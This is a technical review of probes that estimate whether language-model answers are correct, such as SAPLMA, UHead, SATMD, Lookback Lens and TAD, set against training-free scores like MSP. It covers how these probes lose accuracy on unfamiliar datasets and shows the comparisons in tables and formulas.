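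Averaging over the whole answer avoids the search for a single best token. Stacey and colleagues tested this with a small neural network on hidden states. Across two language models and three datasets, the mean PRR on familiar data was 0.58 when the probe used the average over the answer's tokens, and about the same when it used only the last one. It was 0.46 for the last token before the answer and 0.42 for a random token of the answer. Their answers were mostly short, and averaging over a long answer may dilute the few tokens that matter. In a follow-up test by Srey and colleagues, averaging over only the answer tokens of a reasoning text helped some hidden-state probes but badly hurt several probes that use probabilities.

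### Probes that read other signals

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, a small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron) applied to a language model's hidden states and trained on statements that people had marked true or false. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, point out that the language model was given these statements rather than generating them, which is far from how hallucinations arise in use. Later comparisons train SAPLMA on the model's own answers.

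Other probes read attention. At each layer, a language model has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens that determine how much each of them contributes to the current token's hidden state. Lookback Lens, whose original purpose was to find answers that stray from a supplied document, compares the attention to the input with the attention to the text written so far. For token t and one head,

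$$R_t = \frac{A_{\mathrm{input}}(t)}{A_{\mathrm{input}}(t) + A_{\mathrm{written}}(t)},$$

where each A is the average weight per token. If input tokens get 0.03 each and written tokens 0.01 each, the ratio is 0.75. The version that Srey and colleagues test averages the ratio over the answer and gives a linear probe one number per head. With 32 layers of 32 heads, that makes 1,024 numbers, a quarter of the size of a hidden state.

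SATMD measures how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of known correct answers. As Srey and colleagues describe it, the developer computes the mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$ of the token vectors from correct training answers at each layer l. The covariance records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. For a new token, let d be the difference between its hidden state at layer l and that mean. The token's Mahalanobis distance from the correct answers is then

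$$D = \sqrt{d^{\top}\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,d}.$$

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean, so a value of 4 has a distance of 2 if the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2. In many dimensions, the inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which correct answers vary little. SATMD averages the distances over the answer's tokens to get one number per layer, and a small probe learns how to weight these numbers. SATMD uses correctness labels both to select the answers that define the mean and covariance and to fit the probe.

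UHead is a small transformer that reads each token's attention to recent tokens along with the token probabilities. Lookback Lens and SATMD, as described here, average over the tokens before applying the probe, so the order of the tokens is lost. A transformer can instead relate the tokens to each other, so a low-probability token could affect how the network treats the tokens that follow it.

TAD (trainable attention-based dependency) explicitly accounts for how each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Vazhentsev and colleagues give an example in which someone asks Gemma 7B for the language with the most speakers that is not an official language of the United States. The model begins its answer with "Spanish", to which it gave a low probability, but it gives all later tokens high probabilities because they are likely given the ones before them. Averaging over the tokens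 therefore hides the low probability of "Spanish".

Let $q_i$ be the language model's probability for token i and $c_i$ the chance that the token is correct. TAD treats $q_i$ as the chance that token i is correct if the previous token was correct. By the law of total probability,

$$c_i = q_i\,c_{i-1} + g_i\,(1 - c_{i-1}),$$

where $g_i$ is the chance that token i is correct although the previous one was wrong. The language model doesn't supply $g_i$, so TAD trains a regression model to predict it from the attention that token i pays to token i − 1 at every layer and head, together with $c_{i-1}$ and $q_i$. Suppose "Spanish" has a confidence of 0.3, the next token has a probability of 0.95, and the regression model predicts 0.1 for $g_i$. The next token then gets a confidence of 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.36, and not 0.95. TAD combines the token confidences into a score for the answer.

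The training targets come from the same equation solved for $g_i$:

$$g_i = \frac{c_i - q_i\,c_{i-1}}{1 - c_{i-1}}.$$

During training, $c_i$ is 1 if the token appears in the reference text and 0 otherwise. After a correct token, the denominator is therefore zero and the target is undefined, so an implementation needs a special rule for that case. Vazhentsev and colleagues also use softer labels that combine token matching with AlignScore, which make the denominator zero only when AlignScore is exactly 1.

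TAD also assumes that each token depends only on the one before it. Vazhentsev and colleagues support this by reporting that Gemma 7B gave the previous token the most attention in 76% of cases on one dataset. This support is limited, because a wrong date early in a biography can make a sentence wrong fifty tokens later, and TAD can pass on the doubt about the date only through all the tokens in between. Vazhentsev and colleagues still report that TAD beat earlier methods across nine datasets and three language models, with substantial gains on long answers.

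### How the probes compare on familiar data

Srey and colleagues compared many of these signals using the same training procedure. They extracted 19 kinds of features from five language models on seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, then trained a linear probe on each kind. They drew the training and test questions from the same dataset. The table gives averages over all models and datasets for some of the features.

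| What the linear probe reads | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Hidden state of the last token at the last layer | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attention to the two previous tokens | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Internal variance (how much the layers differ, plus entropy) | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Ten largest next-token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.19 |
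| SATMD | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mean of the largest next-token probability | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Adding a token-probability score to the attention features raised AUROC by less than 0.01, and keeping a separate hidden state for every layer lowered it slightly compared with averaging them. Srey and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a multi-layer perceptron or a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns along the feature vector. These more complex probes helped little with strong features but improved weak ones, especially those that consist of a single number. A linear probe on one number can only keep or reverse the order of the answers, whereas a network can learn, for example, that both very high and very low values are signs of a wrong answer.

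SATMD probably has too little data. It has to estimate a covariance matrix over 4,096 dimensions, with more than eight million distinct entries, from at most a few hundred short answers. A larger training set or longer answers might make the distances more reliable. With an ECE of 0.62, its confidence scores were also too poorly calibrated to use as probabilities.

Cross-entropy training doesn't guarantee trustworthy probabilities. In the calibration column, the probe with the best ranking had an average gap of 23 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, perhaps because a probe with thousands of weights overfits a small training set and becomes overconfident. The best-calibrated feature, internal variance, consists of only three numbers.

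In the last row, Srey and colleagues use "MSP" for the average of the largest probability at each step, rather than the product of the answer's probabilities. They also pass this feature through a trained probe, so their ranking shows which inputs suit a trained probe, not how far trained probes outperform training-free scores such as MSP.

Stacey and colleagues did make that comparison, using AlignScore as the grade. Each number below is a PRR averaged over three datasets, again with training and test data from the same source.

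| Estimator | Short answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Short answers, Gemma-2-9B | Long answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Long answers, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (middle layer) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| UHead (one layer) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| MSP | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

SAPLMA and UHead beat MSP in seven of their eight comparisons, but by no more than 0.06 on short answers. Their PRR on long answers is modest, at about 0.3. Adding a second layer to UHead did not improve any of its four averages.

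Lookback Lens ranks second among the 19 features that Srey and colleagues tested, but falls well below MSP on short answers here. The two studies used different datasets, metrics, and labels for training and testing, and neither isolates the cause of the discrepancy. Attention to the input may be more informative for Srey and colleagues' questions, many of which were multiple choice or yes-or-no, than for trivia, but this is a guess. SATMD did poorly in both studies. Hidden states did well in both, so they are the safest choice when the labels come from the domain where the probe will be used. Srey and colleagues found that a few hundred labels gave most of the benefit.

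### What a high score on familiar data shows

If a probe ranks answers well, something in the hidden states correlates with correctness on that dataset, but this doesn't show what it is or that the language model uses it.

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. These probes can only learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, since there is no answer yet to check. They still reached AUROCs of 0.82 with Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.80 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Winobias, far above the best training-free scores. One possible reason is that these models make more mistakes when the correct profession goes against a stereotype. A probe that had learned to recognise such sentences would rank answers well without representing anything about truth in general.

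Probes that read a model's internal states at the exact answer seem to detect more than the difficulty of the question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe scored highest. Since all 30 answer the same question, a probe that detected only question difficulty could not distinguish between them. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on Math, the greedy answer was right 55% of the time, the most common of the 30 answers 57%, and the probe's choice 70%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 63%, 67% and 71%. With the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, however, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, slightly less often than the greedy answer.

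A probe can identify the correct answer even when most samples agree on a wrong one. In an example from Orgad and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked Blaenavon, which is correct. Semantic entropy would be about 0.15 for these samples, indicating high confidence even though 29 of the 30 answers were wrong. Orgad and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a probe succeeds in such situations.

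None of these tests can distinguish a general sign of correctness from a pattern that holds only in one dataset, because the training and test questions share the same topics, format and grader. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are about films, of which the model gets 30% right, and half are about geography, of which it gets 80% right. A probe that recognises only the topic would reach an AUROC of 0.75, as high as the best training-free score on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct. On a new dataset where the model gets 80% of the film questions and 30% of the geography questions right, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.25. Real probes may learn more than the topic, but those that Orgad and colleagues tested on other datasets rarely beat token probabilities.

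## How much trained probes lose on unfamiliar data

The film-and-geography probe is an invented worst case. To test real probes, Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 with ProbeDrift. Its five settings range from training on the test dataset's own training data to using only a single dataset from a different task. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

The test answers came from six datasets. SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) have short answers. PubMedQA (questions about medical research), XSum and CNN/DailyMail (both news summaries) have long ones. For the two summary datasets, the training tasks are reversed, so "different task" means that the probe was trained on question answering.

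### Short answers

The table shows PRR averaged over the three short-answer datasets, with AlignScore used to grade answers in both training and testing. SAPLMA uses the middle layer here, and UHead has one transformer layer.

| Estimator | In distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
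| SAPLMA | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| UHead | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | | | | | |
| SAPLMA | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| UHead | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.18 | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| SATMD | 0.41 | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
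| Lookback Lens | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With Llama, SAPLMA beats MSP by 0.06 when trained on data from the test domain. It trails MSP by 0.11 after leave-one-out training and by 0.22 to 0.31 in the remaining settings.

UHead starts level with SAPLMA but falls much further, to 0.17 in the leave-one-out setting. Part of that fall comes from SciQ, which Stacey and colleagues mention as an exception to otherwise consistent trends. When test answers are graded with ROUGE-L, UHead still loses more than half its score, falling from 0.73 to 0.33.

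With Gemma, UHead is 0.02 ahead of MSP in distribution but 0.30 behind it with leave-one-out training. SAPLMA is behind MSP in both settings, by 0.29 with leave-one-out training.

The probes in the table are not unusually fragile. Stacey and colleagues also tested a last-layer SAPLMA, a two-layer UHead and a variant of SATMD. With Llama, the average PRR of all seven probes drops from 0.50 in distribution to 0.22 in the leave-one-out setting, and to between 0.03 and 0.10 in the other settings.

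The scores don't fall steadily from left to right, although the columns are meant to go from near shift to far shift. SAPLMA does worse after training on medical questions (0.26 with Llama, 0.11 with Gemma) than after training on summaries of chat conversations (0.32 and 0.21), even though the medical questions involve the same task as the test data. Sharing a task is evidently a poor guide to how well a probe will transfer, at least when the probe is trained on a single dataset.

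### Why the MSP scores stay the same

In Stacey and colleagues' results, MSP scores 0.57 with Llama in every column because the five settings differ only in the probes' training data. MSP depends only on the token probabilities of the model's answers, and the test questions, answers and grades are the same in every setting.

The flat row therefore only confirms that MSP doesn't depend on a source domain. It doesn't show how a change of target domain affects MSP. The next table shows this for Llama by comparing results across datasets instead of settings.

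| Test dataset | MSP | SAPLMA, in distribution | SAPLMA, leave-one-out | SAPLMA, one dataset, same task | SAPLMA, several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| CoQA | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| XSum | −0.13 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| PubMedQA | −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
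| CNN/DailyMail | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

MSP's PRR falls from 0.69 on TriviaQA to 0.45 on CoQA, a bigger drop than SAPLMA's average loss of 0.17 between in-distribution and leave-one-out training. But SAPLMA falls by almost as much, from 0.74 to 0.52, even when it is trained on each dataset's own labels, so CoQA answers are probably just harder to rank. A hard target domain lowers PRR for both probes and training-free scores, but only probes also lose PRR when their training data differs from the target data.

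That extra loss varies a lot across datasets. Leave-one-out training lowers SAPLMA's score by 0.06 on SciQ, where it then matches MSP, but by 0.20 on CoQA and 0.26 on TriviaQA. A probe trained on medical questions does no better than chance on CoQA.

Stacey and colleagues chose MSP as their baseline because it had the best short-answer average of the nine training-free scores they compared on these same test sets. This gives MSP a small advantage, but the conclusion also holds with semantic entropy, a weaker baseline. Semantic entropy reached 0.51 with Llama and 0.53 with Gemma, compared with 0.46 and 0.35 for leave-one-out SAPLMA. Perplexity, at 0.45, would have been about level with the Llama probe, mainly because it did badly on SciQ.

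A second worry is noise, since the main results come from one training run per probe. Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the SAPLMA runs with five random seeds. Averaged over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, the results for Llama were:

| Setting | Single run | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
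| Several datasets, different task | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The probe happened to do better than usual under shift in the published run, so its true losses are probably somewhat larger than the main results suggest. Results also vary more between runs as the shift grows. On SciQ, the standard deviation was 0.03 in distribution and 0.10 after training on a different task. Someone who trains one probe and moves it to a new domain can't tell beforehand whether it will do better or worse than usual, and differences of a few hundredths between the far-shift columns mean very little.

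More source data of the same kind barely helped. Increasing the training set from the usual 1,800 examples to 7,200 raised the leave-one-out PRR on these three datasets from 0.36 to 0.40 and the different-task PRR from 0.30 to 0.32.

### Long answers

On the three long-answer datasets, probes lose nearly everything they had.

| Estimator | In distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
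|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, Llama | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| UHead, Llama | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| MSP, Llama | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| SAPLMA, Gemma | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| UHead, Gemma | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| MSP, Gemma | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Several probes score above MSP here, but that means little because MSP is at or below chance. Switching to another training-free score doesn't help much either, since the best average among the nine was 0.10 with Llama and 0.07 with Gemma. On this evidence, neither kind of estimator ranks long answers in a new domain well enough for a developer to use, and only a probe trained on labels from the same dataset worked at all.

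The reliability of this result depends on AlignScore, which agreed only weakly with human preferences on news summaries. On PubMedQA, Llama sometimes answers with just "yes" or "no", and AlignScore grades such answers low. MSP tends to score short answers high, so it would conflict with AlignScore on these cases. The same effect may explain why MSP scores −0.21 on PubMedQA with Gemma while perplexity, which corrects for length, scores 0.20. But both are close to zero with Llama, so answer length can't be the full explanation.

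### A different grader shrinks the loss

Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 to regrade the test answers for the Llama SAPLMA probes, which had been trained on AlignScore labels. Like AlignScore, GPT-5 could give partial credit. The same probes looked more robust under the new grades.

| Answers and test grade | In distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
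|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short, GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Long, AlignScore | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long, GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

On short answers, the probe keeps 81% of its in-distribution PRR in the leave-one-out setting when GPT-5 grades the answers, and 73% when AlignScore does. After training on one dataset from another task, it keeps 66% with GPT-5 grading and 51% with AlignScore. ROUGE-L and exact match give results close to AlignScore's.

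Most of the improvement comes from SciQ. In the setting with several datasets from a different task, with GPT-5 as the grader, PRR rises from 0.35 to 0.63 on SciQ, from 0.33 to 0.44 on CoQA, and only from 0.36 to 0.38 on TriviaQA. On SciQ, the leave-one-out probe scores higher than the in-distribution probe, 0.73 to 0.69. The judge gave less than full marks to fewer than one in eleven SciQ answers, so PRR on SciQ depends on a small number of bad answers and is likely to be unstable.

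There is still some reason to prefer the judge-graded results, because a language-model judge was far more reliable than AlignScore on SciQ in the human check by Srey and colleagues. If the same holds for these answers, some of the loss measured with AlignScore is grading error. But only SAPLMA has judge-graded results, so we can't tell whether MSP would keep its lead. Changing the grader also didn't improve a last-layer SAPLMA under shift in most settings, and the probe's score fell as low as −0.24.

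The training labels also matter. On PubMedQA, a probe trained and tested on GPT-5's grades scored 0.69 in distribution, 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.46 after training on summaries. So the drop to zero on long answers applies to probes with AlignScore labels, not to long answers in general.

### Transfer between benchmarks

Srey and colleagues measured transfer with a different design and found a milder loss for small changes in the data and a severe one for larger changes. They used seven datasets in three groups: short factual questions (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (ARC and CommonsenseQA). They trained a linear probe on each dataset and tested it on the others, which gives 42 pairs of source and target, 10 within a group and 32 across groups.

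The table gives the average AUROC of probes on Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B.

| What the linear probe reads | New dataset, same group | New dataset, different group |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state of the last token at the last layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the two previous tokens | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
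| Ten largest next-token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| SATMD | 0.56 | 0.46 |

In distribution, the first four of these features had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.83, averaged over five language models. Comparing these averages with results from a single model is rough, but it suggests that moving a probe from TriviaQA to SciQ, for example, lowers its AUROC by only a few hundredths. A probe moved from trivia to multiple choice loses most of its value if it uses attention, and about half or more if it uses hidden states. The lookback ratio falls from the best feature in the table to little better than guessing, while internal variance barely changes. Srey and colleagues saw the same broad pattern with Gemma-3-12B, although the individual features ranked quite differently.

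The milder result within a group can be reconciled with ProbeDrift. TriviaQA and SciQ both have short factual questions with answers of a word or two. ProbeDrift's "same task" source is a set of medical questions, which differ from trivia in much more than subject. Similarity between two datasets' questions and answers matters more than whether they nominally share a task.

Every score here passes through a trained probe, as in the comparison on familiar data, so the experiment can't show whether MSP would have done better without training. A loss in ranking also doesn't predict a loss in calibration. Srey and colleagues measured ECE under the same shifts and found that the features with the best AUROC were not always the best calibrated.

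Code is a useful test case because a program can be run against a test suite, so nobody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. For his master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of four open-weight models as they wrote programs. His two benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which consists of algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench, which tests whether a model can use software libraries correctly. He kept all programs for a given problem in the same data split, so that a probe could not score well by recognising a problem from training.

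In distribution, Klassert's best probes reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, higher than any of Srey and colleagues' averages for question answering. He also trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other, and held out whole programming domains. He concludes that probes can transfer between tasks and domains, but that the loss depends on the setting and largely remains a problem for real software projects. This suggests that probes lose performance on unfamiliar data even when the labels are clean, though grading errors can exaggerate the loss. The thesis doesn't cover scores based on output probabilities, so its results measure how well probes transfer, not whether they are worth training.

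### Reports of probes that transfer well

Four groups reported much better results in 2025 alone. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues introduced SATMD; Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues introduced UHead; Obeso, Arditi and colleagues detected invented names and other entities in long texts; and Han, Band and colleagues used linear probes to detect factual errors in long texts.

Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers on probes published since 2024 to find the source of the disagreement. Thirteen tested some kind of shift, and seven of those reported that their method beat, on average, every baseline they compared it with. Those seven include the first three of the 2025 reports, but the survey doesn't cover the fourth.

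In Stacey and colleagues' list, six of the thirteen papers (46%) tested only one kind of shift. They report 54%, and seem to have swapped that figure with the one for papers that tested two kinds. No paper tested all three kinds that the survey distinguishes: leave-one-out, one dataset from the same task, and only datasets from other tasks. Six papers (46%) had no strong training-free baseline such as MSP or perplexity, and eight (61%) had no baseline probe on a hidden state from inside the network.

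These gaps matter because a method can beat every baseline and still lose most of its accuracy. In ProbeDrift, SAPLMA is the best of the seven pure probes in every shifted setting with Llama on short answers, yet it loses between a quarter and three-fifths of its PRR. If Stacey and colleagues had left out MSP and the methods that include it, they could have presented SAPLMA as the most robust estimator available.

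All seven favourable papers lacked at least one of the two strong baselines, but so did five of the six papers without a favourable result. The survey therefore can't show that missing baselines produced the favourable results. The three 2025 reports it covers did include a training-free baseline, so their results need another explanation, which differs from one report to the next.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues reported a favourable result for their method in a leave-one-out setting, which Stacey and colleagues used as the model for their own. ProbeDrift partly confirms the result in that setting. The best of the Vazhentsev group's methods, HUQ-SATMD, uses MSP alone for answers that resemble the training data and a mixture of MSP and SATMD for the rest. With Llama on short answers, it scored 0.59 against 0.57 for MSP. The only other method with a trained part that beat MSP in any shifted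 setting on short answers was a new hybrid that Stacey and colleagues built.

HUQ-SATMD's lead over MSP is too small to rely on. It becomes a deficit of 0.03 when answers are graded with ROUGE-L or exact match, and with Gemma, HUQ-SATMD trails MSP by 0.05. SATMD without MSP scored only 0.35, so most of the combined method's performance comes from MSP, which needs no training. In the next setting, with medical questions as the source, HUQ-SATMD fell to −0.14 with Llama. MSP alone would have scored 0.57, but combining it with the unreliable probe lowered the score.

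Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues trained UHead to judge individual claims within long texts, and tested it on sets of model-written texts about other subjects. Srey and colleagues later reused eight of these sets, with prompts such as "Tell me about the landmark" followed by a name. The sets differ in subject, but the kind of text, its length and the unit of judgment stay almost the same. Stacey and colleagues instead had UHead score whole answers, to compare it with other probes and avoid needing labels for each claim. UHead's collapse in ProbeDrift therefore concerns a different use and doesn't contradict the original report.

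According to Srey and colleagues, Han, Band and colleagues found that simple probes carry over to texts about new entities and to texts by other language models. The format also stayed the same in these tests.

Srey and colleagues measured how much a probe's performance drops under such a change of subject. They trained a linear probe on the last hidden state with 256 labelled claims from biographies, then tested it on the eight sets from Shelmanov and colleagues, which cover other biographies, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. The table gives AUROC, with mean token entropy as a training-free comparison.

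| Language model | Probe, biographies like those in training | Probe, average of the eight other sets | Mean token entropy, average of the eight other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The probe's score falls by 0.10 to 0.16 although the format barely changes, and entropy does better than the probe with Qwen and Llama and about equally well with Gemma. Even on a second set of biographies, the Qwen probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.65. These results are worse than those in the favourable reports but don't necessarily refute them, partly because the training set was small. The judge also had reference documents only for the biographies used in training, so the standard for a correct claim changed along with the subject. With Qwen, the judge accepted 33% of the claims in the training biographies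 and 67% to 89% of those in the other sets.

The findings of **Obeso, Arditi and colleagues** are the hardest to explain away. According to the survey, they tested two kinds of shift, including a change of task, on at least three datasets, with a training-free baseline. Their detector combines a linear probe with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds small trained matrices to the language model. They trained it on 10,000 examples with a label for each entity, drawn from TriviaQA and two sets of long factual texts.

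Stacey and colleagues ran the released probes for Llama on their own six test sets. The average PRR was 0.38 on short answers, a little below leave-one-out SAPLMA, and −0.02 on long ones. They conclude that the larger training set, detailed labels and fine-tuning did not make the probes more robust. But they had to treat each answer as a single entity, and a 50-word summary usually contains several. This mismatch probably lowered the scores considerably, because the probes reached only 0.37 on TriviaQA even though it was part of their training data. That is half of what SAPLMA reached with training data from the same source and well below MSP's 0.69. The scores on unfamiliar datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well the probes find invented entities in new kinds of text.

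## Why a learned correctness signal fails to carry over

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the hidden states there probably still carry information about which answers are correct, but the probe trained on the source domain fails to use it. ProbeDrift mostly rules out the possibility that this information is missing, since probes trained on the new dataset's own labels still work.

A learned correctness signal may fail to carry over because information about correctness lies along a different direction in the model's activations for each dataset. The directions could differ because probes learn surface cues such as topic or phrasing, or because a language model has separate signals of correctness for separate skills.

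### The same information in a different direction

To see what changes under shift, Stacey and colleagues projected the middle-layer hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B onto a plane. They chose the plane with partial least squares, which looks for directions along which hidden states and grades rise together. For n training answers with hidden states $h_i$ and grades $y_i$, the first direction is proportional to

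$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})(h_i-\bar{h}),$$

where the bars mark averages. Answers with above-average grades pull the direction towards their hidden states, and answers with below-average grades push it away. The second direction comes from repeating the step on the variation that the first leaves over.

A plane fitted to TriviaQA answers partly separated right from wrong answers in the TriviaQA test set. The two groups overlapped more with a plane fitted to the leave-one-out mix, and the separation largely disappeared with one fitted to news and chat summaries. The table gives the rank correlation between the grades predicted from the plane and the actual grades, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each cell lists the correlation for the training answers first, then for the test answers.

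| Test dataset | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.74, 0.52 | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.55, 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.60, 0.54 | 0.57, 0.26 | 0.55, 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | 0.38, 0.35 | 0.62, −0.07 | 0.55, −0.09 |

With PubMedQA held out, the leave-one-out plane fits its own training answers much better (0.62) than a plane fitted to PubMedQA fits its own (0.38). Yet it does not help predict which PubMedQA test answers are correct. The training mix contained a clear pattern that did not hold in the target domain.

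A little algebra shows how this can happen. A linear probe scores an answer as w · h plus a constant. If right answers in the target domain have the average hidden state $\mu_R$ and wrong answers have $\mu_W$, the gap between their average scores is

$$w\cdot(\mu_R-\mu_W).$$

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. In the source domain, right answers have a higher first number than wrong ones, so the probe learns w = (1, 0). In the target domain, right answers have a higher second number, and the first number is no different. The gap between the probe's average scores for right and wrong answers is then zero, and the probe does no better than chance, although a new probe with w = (0, 1) would work. If right answers in the target domain had a lower first number, the gap would be negative, and the old probe would tend to rank wrong answers above right ones.

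Srey and colleagues did sometimes see rankings reverse with features that reduce the hidden states to one number. Two such features measure how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer. A linear probe on one number can only keep or reverse the order in which that number ranks the answers, so probes trained on different source datasets sometimes learned opposite directions and ranked the same target answers in nearly opposite order. A probe trained on another dataset could even beat one trained on the target dataset, because the target-trained probe had estimated the direction badly. Srey and colleagues warn against reading this as a benefit of distribution shift.

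Their averages suggest that the problem is not confined to those two features. With Qwen-3-8B, a probe on next-token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.39 when trained on one dataset and tested on another in the same group. An average that far below 0.5 suggests that the probe learned the wrong direction more often than the right one. Entropy as a training-free score can't learn a wrong direction, because the developer decides in advance that low entropy means high confidence.

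Probes on whole hidden states lost much of their signal between groups of datasets, but on average their rankings did not reverse.

### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of a question or answer that correlates with correctness in one dataset but has nothing to do with truth. The film-and-geography probe used topic as its cue. Length, format and phrasing can also be cues.

On the plane fitted to PubMedQA, the answers form two clusters. The smaller one holds bare "yes" or "no" answers, which AlignScore grades low, and the larger one holds answers with an explanation. A probe can do somewhat better just by telling the two clusters apart. Stacey and colleagues point out that this isn't enough for good performance. In distribution, better and worse answers also separate to some extent within the larger cluster.

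Changing the grader gives stronger evidence that the probe learns more than correctness. The PubMedQA probe had a PRR of 0.69 when trained and tested on GPT-5's grades. The same probe's PRR fell to −0.08 when AlignScore graded the same test answers, and to −0.35 when ROUGE-L did. Some of what the probe learned must therefore be specific to how GPT-5 grades. For example, GPT-5 may accept a bare "yes" that AlignScore and ROUGE-L mark down for its brevity, in which case the same cue would predict a high grade from GPT-5 and low grades from the other two.

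If cues are the cause, more flexible probes might pick up more of them and transfer worse, but the evidence is mixed. Srey and colleagues found that higher-capacity probes generally did transfer worse, and suggest that they capture dataset-specific patterns. But when Stacey and colleagues added or removed SAPLMA layers, leave-one-out PRR stayed between 0.26 and 0.30.

Negation is a cleaner test. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, though they share nearly all their words. A probe that has only learned that "Paris" and "France" belong together would give both a high score. It would perform very well on affirmative statements but rank false negated statements above true ones.

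Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in 2024 that probes trained to recognise true statements do not carry over to negated ones, and they attributed this to the probing methods. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the cause lies in the language model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated statements from the same topic. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

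| Language model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

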